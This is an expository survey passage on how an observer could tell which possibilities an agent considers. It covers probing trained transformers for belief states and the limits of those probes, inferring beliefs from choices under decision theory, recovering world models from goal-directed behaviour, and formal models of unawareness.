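Each of the last three rows groups several pasts. For example, 11 and 010 belong together because both are followed by 0, then 1, then a random bit. After at most three bits, the listener knows whether a 0, a 1 or a random bit comes next, and from then on the past always belongs to one of these three rows, which correspond to the causal states. Two pasts can belong to different rows even if they give the same probabilities for the next bit. After both 01 and 10, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the next two bits can both be 0 only after 01.

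Someone who knew only how often each string of bits occurs, and nothing about the three positions in the cycle, would arrive at the same seven rows.

The method would also settle how many positions to attribute to the device that counts ticks between beeps. The ring of four and the ring of eight produce the same beeps, so the method finds four causal states even if the real ring has eight positions. Causal states describe the source of the observations rather than any particular agent. They are the distinctions a perfect predictor has to make, and a real agent may make fewer.

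### Looking for belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network makes these distinctions. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. For each symbol, a transformer's successive layers compute lists of numbers called activations. The sequences came from Mess3, a source with three hidden states that emits A, B or C. Each state emits one symbol most often but can emit any of the three. A perfect predictor's beliefs about the hidden state are three probabilities that add up to one, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

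The researchers then used linear regression to find weighted sums of the final layer's 64 activations that would give the three probabilities. This read-out, called a probe, closely reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to a fifth of the sequences also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted a probe to them, it put every sequence at the centre of the triangle.

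They repeated the experiment with a source that sends two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. A perfect predictor of this source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same chance for the next bit. No single layer contained the whole pattern, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the beliefs read from the network ($R^2$ = 0.95), while differences in next-bit predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. The network therefore distinguished between many pasts that give the same chance for the next bit, although it was trained only to predict that bit.

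These results concern probabilistic beliefs. Every Mess3 state can emit every symbol, so no sequence rules out a state, and a perfect predictor's set of possible states always contains all three. The Mess3 experiment therefore can't show a network excluding a state, though it can show which states the network distinguishes.

A network may not encode a list of states at all. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary networks on a process called the Bloch Walk. No source with a finite number of hidden states can generate this process, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it compactly. The trained networks' activations matched this compact description. The researchers also tested two controls, untrained networks, which did badly, and an approximation with a finite list of states based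 on the last three symbols. They concluded that networks learn the smallest description of the data, whether or not it is a list of states.

The shape of the space of beliefs affects whether a set of possible worlds can be read off from it. A point inside a triangle corresponds to exactly one mixture of the corners, so it determines how likely each state is. The Bloch Walk beliefs lie in a disc, where every point on the rim stands for certainty. A point inside the disc corresponds to many different mixtures of rim points, and the network's activations don't determine which mixture contains the possibilities the network takes into account.

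When the world has several parts, networks tend to encode beliefs about each part separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of symbols. Joint beliefs about all five could vary in $3^5 - 1$, or 242, dimensions, but separate beliefs about each need only $5 \times 2$, or 10. About 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations before training, and 11 did after. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs about the five sources depend on one another. The networks still learned the ten-dimensional encoding first. With heavy noise they later added dimensions, but with 20 per cent noise they stayed close to ten, which made them somewhat less accurate.

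Separate beliefs can't represent every belief set. Lang's agent might believe that exactly one of two switches is on. If it stored only its beliefs about each switch separately, it would record that each may be on or off. Those records allow all four combinations, including the two the agent had ruled out.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice. The variable could move only between neighbouring values on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new network on the text and compared a probe's output with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made. The fit was moderate ($R^2$ = 0.49). The probe identified the current value 58 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the ideal observer.

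Most of that fit came from recognising each value's effect on the words. A second network, trained on text whose hidden variable could jump from any value to any other, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. The two networks did equally well up to the variable's first move, where knowing the ring doesn't help. The first network's activations gave more direct evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged them for each value and tried to fit the eight averages to a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the first network but ranked near the middle for the second.

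### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation of whether a sentence is true should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

A probe should give mostly true answers to questions the model ought to be able to answer, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a good score on a limited set of sentences proves little. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested other researchers' probes, which were right more than 80 per cent of the time about common facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

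A coherent probe should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. Researchers can test this without knowing where the cup is. But many things other than belief are coherent. For example, a probe whose outputs matched what is true in some other possible world would pass the test perfectly.

If a representation is uniform, the same probe works for cities, numbers and plants. Without uniformity, researchers couldn't rely on the probe for subjects where they don't already know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in current models. The activations that separate true from false statements about cities seem to differ between statements with and without a negation.

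To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and see what the model does. Suppose a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, they have evidence that it was using the representation. Usually it is harder to predict how a model that uses the representation would respond, because the response also depends on the model's goals. A model whose goal is to deceive will also do better with true beliefs, but it will say different things from an honest model.

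The belief states in the Mess3 experiment are automatically coherent, since probabilities for the three states fix the probability of every proposition about them. Accuracy is harder to assess because the researchers fitted their probe to the beliefs of a perfect reasoner. If a network had left out one of the states, they would have seen only a poorer fit. To find out which state was missing, they would have had to try fitting the beliefs of reasoners that consider fewer states.

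### Information that the network doesn't use

A robot that stores two position readings but consults only the latest carries information it doesn't use, and probes can pick up such information. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols. Probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93 when the symbols revealed the states clearly, and 0.78 when they revealed very little. But probes on an untrained network did about as well, as did probes given only the last four symbols. Even a network with random weights passes on some of its input, and a probe can recover the beliefs from that. Probes did much worse on the untrained networks of Riechers and colleagues, probably because the processes in that study depend more on the distant past.

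Even Shai and colleagues' Mess3 probe has this problem. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted a probe to the same trained network by ordinary regression, and it read out the network's beliefs almost perfectly. But when they changed the activations in a way that, according to the probe, should have changed those beliefs, the network's predictions barely changed.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently of one another, the weight on each direction is

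$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ is how much the activations vary along it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can then receive an enormous weight because of a tiny correlation with the belief. In the Mess3 network, a single direction of this kind held over 90 per cent of the probe's squared weight.

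With a suitable penalty, the probe's read-out error was about 40 times larger, and the fractal looked distorted. But changing the activations along the probe's directions shifted the network's predictions roughly as the theory required, with an error of 0.002, down from 0.214. These directions were also fairly close to those Emneby and colleagues found by searching directly for changes that affect the output. The network seems to use something like the predicted belief state, although the most accurate read-out of that state came from activations the network does not use.

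Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, ran similar tests on existing language models, which had to work out an unfamiliar source from one long sequence. They copied activations from one sequence into the model's processing of another and checked whether its predictions changed to match. For one type of source, they could decode the ideal beliefs from the first few layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, but copying those layers' activations did not affect the predictions, while copying activations from later layers did. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, they could decode the beliefs but could not change the predictions even by copying all the activations at a given layer and position.

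Of the model's representations, a summary of the last few symbols affected its predictions most. The model combined this summary with a rule it had learned from the sequence so far. Dai and colleagues conclude that these models approximate ideal reasoning instead of carrying it out. An agent that works like this can lose track of a hidden state if the evidence for it is too old, so an observer who assumed the agent had a perfect reasoner's beliefs would overestimate how much it had ruled out.

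Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found another departure from ideal reasoning halfway through a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. An ideal reasoner revises its latest belief with each new symbol. The transformer first adds up a separate correction for every past symbol, and in one version of Mess3 a correction's weight is multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back. The sums form a fractal with a different shape from that of the true beliefs, and the next stage turns it into a close match for them. An observer therefore has to decide which stage of the computation to read.

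The results of interventions also depend on the observer's choices. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm with any network if the rules for translating activations into the algorithm's states can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, even networks with random weights passed intervention tests almost perfectly. Researchers therefore need to limit how complicated the translation may be, as they do with interpretation maps.

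The usual limit is to allow only weighted sums. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that neuroscientists have criticised this both as too permissive and as too strict, but it cites no known case of a pretrained language model using a variable encoded in any other way. Other encodings are possible in principle. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without encoding its belief states as weighted sums. The restriction is still useful because it prevents all the reasoning from happening in the translation, and it gave Emneby and colleagues a test that their first probe failed.

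### When nobody knows which states to look for

In most of these experiments, the researchers had built the source and could calculate what a perfect predictor would believe. Nobody can do this for ordinary text. The definition of causal states still applies, but using it would require knowing the probability of every continuation of every text. Shai and colleagues (2024) expect a full set of belief states for natural language to need more dimensions than a network has, so a network would have to compress them in some unknown way.

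In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in the language model Gemma-2-9B without a list of states to look for. Levinson grouped related features from the 16,384 that an earlier analysis had extracted from the model's activations, then looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. This produced 13 candidates.

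A group of features can fill a triangle without encoding beliefs if each feature responds to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next word better than the best single feature. Five candidate groups passed on points near the corners, in the interior, or both. Three randomly assembled groups failed on both.

Only one of the five also gave good results when Levinson pushed the model towards a corner and checked whether its text changed accordingly. It scored 0.42, while the random groups scored up to 0.36. The corners seemed to stand for text in the first, second and third person. But the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in ordinary text, and the group's advantage in prediction disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain between the three. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

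A language model other than Gemma proposed the labels "first person" and "second person" after reading examples from near each corner. A search like Levinson's can therefore find distinctions that a network makes without the observer listing them first, but someone still has to interpret which states of the world they correspond to.

It also can't find a state that the network doesn't represent. If a trader has never conceived of a negative oil price, a complete map of the trader's brain wouldn't show that the possibility is missing. To notice that, an observer would have to compare the map with a list from another source that includes negative prices.

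## Whether choices can single out one set of worlds

Suppose an observer sees a woman leave home with an umbrella and wants to know which kinds of weather she takes into account. The observer assumes that the outcomes have these utilities for her.

| Act | Rain | Dry | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Her belief set could be any of seven. If she goes by the worst case, taking the umbrella is the better choice for each of the four sets that contain rain, because leaving it at home could bring her 0. If she goes by the average and counts each state in her set equally, only {rain} and {rain, snow} fit her choice to take it. With {rain, dry}, for example, taking the umbrella averages 5 and leaving it at home averages 6, so she would have left it. An observer who assumes that she goes by averages will therefore conclude that she has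 ruled out a dry day, while one who assumes that she goes by worst cases can't tell whether she has.

The conclusion also depends on the utilities. If getting wet is worth −10 to her instead of 0, all four sets with rain fit under the average rule too.

| Decision rule | Utility of getting wet | Belief sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0 or −10 | {rain}, {rain, dry}, {rain, snow}, {rain, dry, snow} |
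| Best average | 0 | {rain}, {rain, snow} |
| Best average | −10 | {rain}, {rain, dry}, {rain, snow}, {rain, dry, snow} |

In every row, each set that fits without snow also fits with snow added, so her choice never shows whether she takes snow into account. Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule of attributing the largest set that fits would include snow, but only as a precaution.

One choice is not much evidence. Further choices could settle some of these questions, but others would stay open even if the observer saw every choice the agent could ever make.

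### Probability and importance

Suppose that the woman gives each state a probability and picks the act with the highest expected utility,

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, u(a(s), s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(a(s), s)$ is the utility, in that state, of the outcome that act $a$ has there. The utility of an outcome can depend on the state, as it did for Savage's Jones, who valued a convertible more if he had a holiday in the sun.

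As with the dinner menus, an observer can divide a state's probability by some number and multiply all the utilities in that state by the same number without changing any choice. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one again doesn't change any choice either, because it changes the value of every act in the same proportion. The table shows two descriptions of the woman with the umbrella that differ in this way. Each cell gives the state's probability, then the utilities of taking the umbrella and of leaving it.

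| Description | Rain | Dry | Snow | Value of taking it | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is likelier | 1/2; 5 and 0 | 1/4; 5 and 12 | 1/4; 2 and 3 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Rain matters more | 1/3; 10 and 0 | 1/3; 5 and 12 | 1/3; 2 and 3 | 5.67 | 5.00 |

She may give rain a probability of one half, or she may give it a probability of one third and care twice as much about what happens to her when it rains. Her other choices would not show which is true, because the two descriptions rank all possible acts in the same order. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, conclude that there is no obvious way to decide which list of probabilities, if either, represents a person's beliefs. The usual solution is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls this assumption "arbitrary and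 untestable", because the true utilities could have a different scale in each state even if the person's preferences pass Savage's test for state-independence.

Sometimes the test fails, and the observer gets a warning. In an example from Karni and Schmeidler, a person values money at its face value if he is alive, but only at its square root if he is dead. He can bet on an event with a probability of 1/20 in which he is alive, or on one with a probability of 1/3 in which he is dead. If the prize is 100, the bets are worth 5 and 3.3 to him, and he prefers to bet on being alive. If the prize is 25, they are worth 1.25 and 1.67, and he prefers to bet on being dead. An observer who inferred from his bets which event he thinks more likely would reach opposite conclusions for the two prizes.

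Karni and Schmeidler suggest counting the first dollar gained as equally valuable in every state, a convention that gives a single list of probabilities. Economists can then keep useful results, such as the theorem that a cautious investor buys some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is positive. But Karni and Schmeidler warn that these probabilities may not represent the investor's beliefs, and the list can change when the investor gets richer.

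This doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict choices. If new information rules out some states, the observer can update either list of probabilities by the ordinary rule. The updated lists differ, but they lead to the same preferences.

It also matters less for belief sets than for probabilities. Dividing a positive probability by a number never makes it zero, so all these descriptions give the same belief set if that set contains every state with a positive probability. They can give different sets if the agent may leave out states that it finds too implausible. Someone who insures her house against fire may think a fire fairly likely, or extremely unlikely but dreadful. An observer who counts only states with a probability above 1 per cent would include the fire only in the first case, although she buys the same policy in both.

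### States in which nothing matters to the agent

An observer can remove a state if all outcomes have the same utility in it, because such a state adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act and so never affects a choice. For example, a man who never thinks about who will inherit his money may be certain that he will survive the year, or he may not care what happens to his money after he dies. Karni and Schmeidler call an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts that differ only in that event, so the man's death is null in both cases.

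Whether choices can single out one set of worlds depends on the decision rule. If the man judged acts by their worst cases and regarded death as the worst outcome however he had arranged his affairs, then every act would have the same worst case when he took death into account, and he would have no preference among them. An observer who saw him prefer one act to another could therefore conclude that he was ignoring death.

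For an agent that maximises expected utility, the observer needs another kind of evidence. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind 1983) adds the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Suppose the observer asks the woman what she would do if rain, dry weather and snow were equally likely. If her utilities are those in the first table, taking the umbrella is worth 4 on average and leaving it is worth 5, so she will say she would leave it. If rain matters twice as much to her, taking it is worth 5.67 and leaving it is worth 5, so she will say she would take it. Her answer shows how much she cares about rain, and her actual choices then show how likely she thinks it is.

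*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and does not guarantee a single answer. It defends Karni and Schmeidler's approach instead. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) develops that approach using preferences between lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as "rain, with an umbrella" and "dry, without one". The resulting probabilities are unique only within a certain set of states.

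*A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) shows how such lotteries can reveal that a state has probability zero. It calls a state "obviously null" if the person ignores what happens in it when making real choices but cares about what happens in it when choosing between imaginary lotteries. Suppose the man says that if he were to die this year, he would want his sister to have his money. If his real choices take no account of this, he must be giving his death this year a probability of zero. But if he says he wouldn't care who got the money, the observer still doesn't know whether he considers his death possible.

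Karni and Safra are mainly concerned with people who don't know what mood they will be in. Someone may prefer hearing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood to hearing Mozart's Requiem when depressed, but since nobody can choose between those moods, the preference "can only be expressed verbally". An observer who uses such statements is no longer relying on choices alone.

### When the observer can choose the states

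So far the observer has had a fixed list of states. If the list can change, almost any behaviour can look like the maximisation of expected utility. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be green or blue. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". If the only states are the three colours, these choices conflict. The first implies that the bettor thinks red is more likely than green, and the second implies the opposite, since blue wins both two-colour bets.

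Grabiszewski adds one peculiar state, Z, in which the bets on red and on "green or blue" both win and the other two bets lose. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Bet | Red (0.32) | Green (0.32) | Blue (0.32) | Z (0.04) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | wins | loses | loses | wins | 0.36 |
| Green | loses | wins | loses | loses | 0.32 |
| Green or blue | loses | wins | wins | wins | 0.68 |
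| Red or blue | wins | loses | wins | loses | 0.64 |

Both choices now have the better chance of winning. Z could have an even smaller probability, as long as it isn't zero. No ball can make both bets win, but Grabiszewski suggests that the state could represent a person's misunderstanding of the experiment or a mistake in working out the odds. In a version with two urns, a slight suspicion that the experimenter is cheating has the same effect. An observer therefore has at least two explanations. The person may take only the three colours into account and not maximise expected utility, or she may maximise it with a belief set that also contains something else.

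The general result allows the observer to change only the states, not the outcomes, the agent's ranking of the acts, or the outcomes the agent thinks each act might have. Grabiszewski proves that for a finite number of acts and outcomes, some list of states and probabilities will make the agent an expected-utility maximiser if two conditions hold. The agent must rank all acts consistently, including acts whose outcome is certain, and must rank each act with an uncertain outcome strictly between its best and worst outcomes.

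The proof uses Karni's recipe, in which a state assigns an outcome to every act. The observer finds outcome probabilities that give each act the right expected utility, then multiplies these probabilities across acts to get the probability of each state. For Ellsberg's four bets this produces 16 states, 13 of them impossible. Under the probabilities that Grabiszewski tries first, the three sensible states have a total probability of only 18 per cent. The version with Z is much more plausible, and there are many other versions, so neither the states nor their probabilities are unique.

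The theorem does exclude some behaviour. Ann knows that a holiday in Georgia would be good and that one in Hawaii might be good or bad. She chooses Hawaii because she wants to find out what it is like. If the only outcomes are a good holiday and a bad one, no list of states can explain her choice, because a holiday that might be bad cannot be worth more than one that is certain to be good. But few people would want to base a theory of belief on cases like Ann's.

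Grabiszewski explains that researchers could run a larger experiment, adding bets that pay differently in Z to see whether people care. To reject expected utility, they would have to rule out every extra state that could reconcile it with people's choices. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, take Grabiszewski's result to show that expected utility by itself has "little empirical content", and that the content comes from what the states and outcomes mean. They build the states out of statements that matter to the agent's own decisions, such as "the broker recommends a purchase of IBM". This limits the states like Z that an observer can invent, but the observer must then find out which statements the agent uses.

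### Preferences and planning errors

An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants or how well it plans also can't infer its preferences from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent an agent by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner.

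Four different descriptions fit everything the woman with the umbrella does. She may plan well and want to stay dry. She may want to get wet but always do the opposite of what would achieve it. She may value nothing and carry an umbrella purely out of habit, or she may value only carrying an umbrella.

Choosing the simplest description would not settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Describing her as a creature of habit adds almost nothing to the program for her behaviour, so that description is among the simplest. The description on which she wants to get wet is about as simple as the one on which she wants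 to stay dry, because it only reverses the reward function and the planner.

An accurate description of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, since nobody has written such a description. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct description is the shortest, but they would have to know it first.

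This affects beliefs as well as preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the causes of irrational behaviour. The observer can explain the woman's umbrella by supposing that she wants to get wet and thinks umbrellas attract rain. More observations would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the environment and can predict everything she will do.

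People nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

### Bets with known stakes

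If the observer does know the agent's utilities and decision rule, a few well-chosen questions can identify the whole belief set. Suppose the woman can have a guaranteed utility of 1, or take a bet that is worth 2 in rain and in dry weather but −10 in snow. If snow is not in her belief set, she expects a certain 2 and takes the bet. If snow is in the set, the worst case is −10 and the average is at most −2, so she refuses under either rule. Two similar bets, one that loses only in rain and one that loses only in dry weather, would show whether those states are in the set.

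The method is less decisive if she weighs states by their probabilities. She then takes the bet as long as she gives snow a probability below 1/12. With a loss of 998 instead of 10, the limit would be 1/1,000. Larger losses lower the limit further, but no finite loss will show that she gives snow a probability of exactly zero. The observer must also be right that the loss matters as much to her in snow as in other weather.

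An agent's choices before and after receiving information can provide another kind of evidence. In Minardi and Savochkin's *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating* (2016), an investor considers shares in a firm that will pay out its profits and close at the end of the year. The observer lists three states.

| State | Mid-year profit | Final payment per share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand, and the firm expands | low | $4 |
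| Strong demand, and the firm does not expand | high | $2 |
| Weak demand | low | $1 |

At the start of the year, the investor will pay for an option that has value only if the final payment is above $3, so she must think that $4 is possible. But if the mid-year report shows a low profit, she will pay no more than $1 for a share, as if $4 were impossible. No probabilities for the three states explain both choices. Minardi and Savochkin suggest that she doesn't realise that profits can be low because the firm is expanding. An observer who looked only at her choices at the start of the year would have missed this.

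They prove that if her preferences meet certain consistency conditions, her choices before and after each possible piece of information reveal exactly how she groups the observer's states. The result assumes that the observer's list already contains every distinction she makes and that information never gives her a new idea.

### Recovering a model from many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment and has to infer the agent's goal. McGregor and colleagues let the observer vary both the environment and the goal, which leaves many combinations that fit the agent's behavior. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by giving an agent many goals and working out from its actions what model of the environment it must have learned.

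In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. An action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and a full list of these probabilities is a world model. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

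Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a robot's gripper is to hold a can when it closes. The observer asks the robot to try ten times and offers it two ways to succeed: hold the can at most $r$ times, or hold it more than $r$ times. The options have different first moves, so the observer can see which one the robot is aiming for. If the gripper works 70 per cent of the time, a perfect robot will aim for "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 or less and for "at most $r$" when it is 7 or more. From the switch at 7, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 65 and 74 per cent. A hundred attempts would narrow the range to about one percentage point.

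For an agent that is less than perfect, the switch may come too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$ still satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the greatest depth of goal that the agent can handle and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If $P$ is 1/2, $n$ is 101 and the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the error is at most 0.1. The agent's actions must therefore carry fairly accurate information about the environment, even though it fails often.

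The method needs goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals it must reach in the next step, even perfect performance puts no limits on the probabilities. With longer goals, the method can work better than the theorem guarantees. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle goals with more steps.

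The method is weakest for very unlikely events, where it is most needed to determine a belief set. If $P$ is 1/10,000, $n$ is 101 and the agent is perfect, the error can be as large as 0.0014, or 14 times the true probability. The estimate could then be zero, so the observer can't tell whether the agent treats the event as rare or as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited depth of goals, may never need to learn about some rare events.

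The theorem also concerns the real environment. Because the agent succeeds there, its behaviour must fit the true probabilities. To recover what the agent itself believes, Richens and colleagues instead assume that it acts almost as well as possible by its own world model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then returns the agent's own model, within the same limits on error. This assumption is weaker than Savage's axioms, since the agent need not rank all its options, but it still requires the agent to have a world model and act consistently on it. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, it does not meet this requirement, and the observer could underestimate what it knows.

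Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires such an agent to achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success. Otherwise it could toss a coin between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$" every time, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the observer could ask the robot either to hold the can on the first attempt or to drop it three times in a row. If a perfect robot aims to hold it, its gripper must work at least 32 per cent of the time.

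Cifuentes also proves that the result holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Because there is no time limit, the agent can move at random after its first move until it happens to complete the required attempts. It only has to know at the start which option is more likely to succeed, and it may never find out that it has reached its goal.

This works because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent no longer needs to know the underlying world. A robot that can't tell two rooms apart could achieve every goal about what it sees without modelling how the rooms differ. Richens and colleagues also assume that the theorist lists the states in advance. If the list contains the robot's possible positions but no state in which its sensor is stuck, no goal can refer to a stuck sensor, and the recovered model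 will leave out that possibility even if the robot allows for it.

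## Whether a state was ruled out or never considered

Suppose two oil traders act as if the price could not fall below zero. One has considered a negative price and ruled it out, while the other has never thought of one. An observer would leave negative prices out of both belief sets and conclude that both traders believe the price will stay at zero or above. The first trader does believe this, and she could say so, bet on it, and change her mind if given a reason. The second trader can do none of these things until something brings the possibility to mind.

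*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) illustrates the difference with two maps of Australia. One has a symbol for kangaroos in its key but none on the map, so it represents Australia as having no kangaroos. The other has no such symbol in its key, so it doesn't represent whether Australia has kangaroos. Elliott adds that being unaware of a proposition also differs from suspending judgement about it, because people can suspend judgement only about something they have considered. The second trader therefore hasn't suspended judgement about negative prices either.

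### Unawareness in a single state space

If an agent's information sets form a partition, then whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations will forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know.

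Some theorists therefore gave up partitions. In an example that Dekel and colleagues discuss, Dr. Watson is in a house where the dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at intruding dogs. There are three states: a human intruder came (a), a dog came (b), or nobody came (c). If Watson hears a bark or a howl, he works out who came. If he hears nothing, he fails to infer that nobody came and still considers all three states possible. The sets of states he considers possible in a, b and c are therefore {a}, {b} and {a, b, c}, which overlap and so don't form a partition. In state c, he doesn't know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he considers state a possible, and in that state he would know. He therefore seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

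However, this model has an odd consequence. Suppose Watson counts as unaware of an event if he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on without end. He is then unaware of a human intruder only in state c, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is {c}. But he is aware of {c}, because he always knows that he doesn't know it. So in this model he is aware of the very thing he has failed to think of. A person may suspect that there are things he hasn't thought of, but he can't have a particular one of them in mind.

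### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues prove that this problem affects every model of the same general kind. Let $K(E)$ be the set of states in which the agent knows event $E$, let $U(E)$ be the set in which it is unaware of $E$, and let $\neg E$ be the set of states outside $E$. The theorem assumes that four conditions hold for every event.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
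| Plausibility | $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K \neg K(E)$ | An agent that is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that it doesn't know $E$ |
| KU-introspection | $K U(E) = \varnothing$ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of $E$ |
| AU-introspection | $U(E) \subseteq U U(E)$ | An agent that is unaware of $E$ is unaware of being unaware of it |
| Necessitation | $K(S) = S$ | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state |

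If all four hold, the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof takes one line:

$$U(E) \subseteq U U(E) \subseteq \neg K \neg K U(E) = \neg K(S) = \varnothing.$$

Suppose the second trader is unaware of a negative price. By AU-introspection, he is also unaware of being unaware of it. Plausibility then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware. But by KU-introspection, he never knows that he is unaware, so "he doesn't know that he is unaware" is true in every state. By necessitation, he knows this, which contradicts what plausibility implied. He therefore can't be unaware of a negative price.

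Necessitation holds in every model with information sets or belief sets, because these are always subsets of the state space. The proof doesn't require that what an agent knows is true, so it also works for belief.

Weaker conditions don't help much. Dekel and colleagues replace necessitation with the assumption that an agent that knows $E$ also knows everything $E$ implies. An agent that is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing. They also try assuming only that an agent knows obvious truths about whatever it is aware of, such as "if the price is negative, it is negative". An agent that is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and again knows nothing.

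Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to using each state in these models as both the analyst's description of a way the world might be and the agent's own. If the trader has never thought of a negative price, his descriptions shouldn't mention it. They therefore suggest adding subjective states, in which some propositions are neither true nor false.

### Keeping ordinary states

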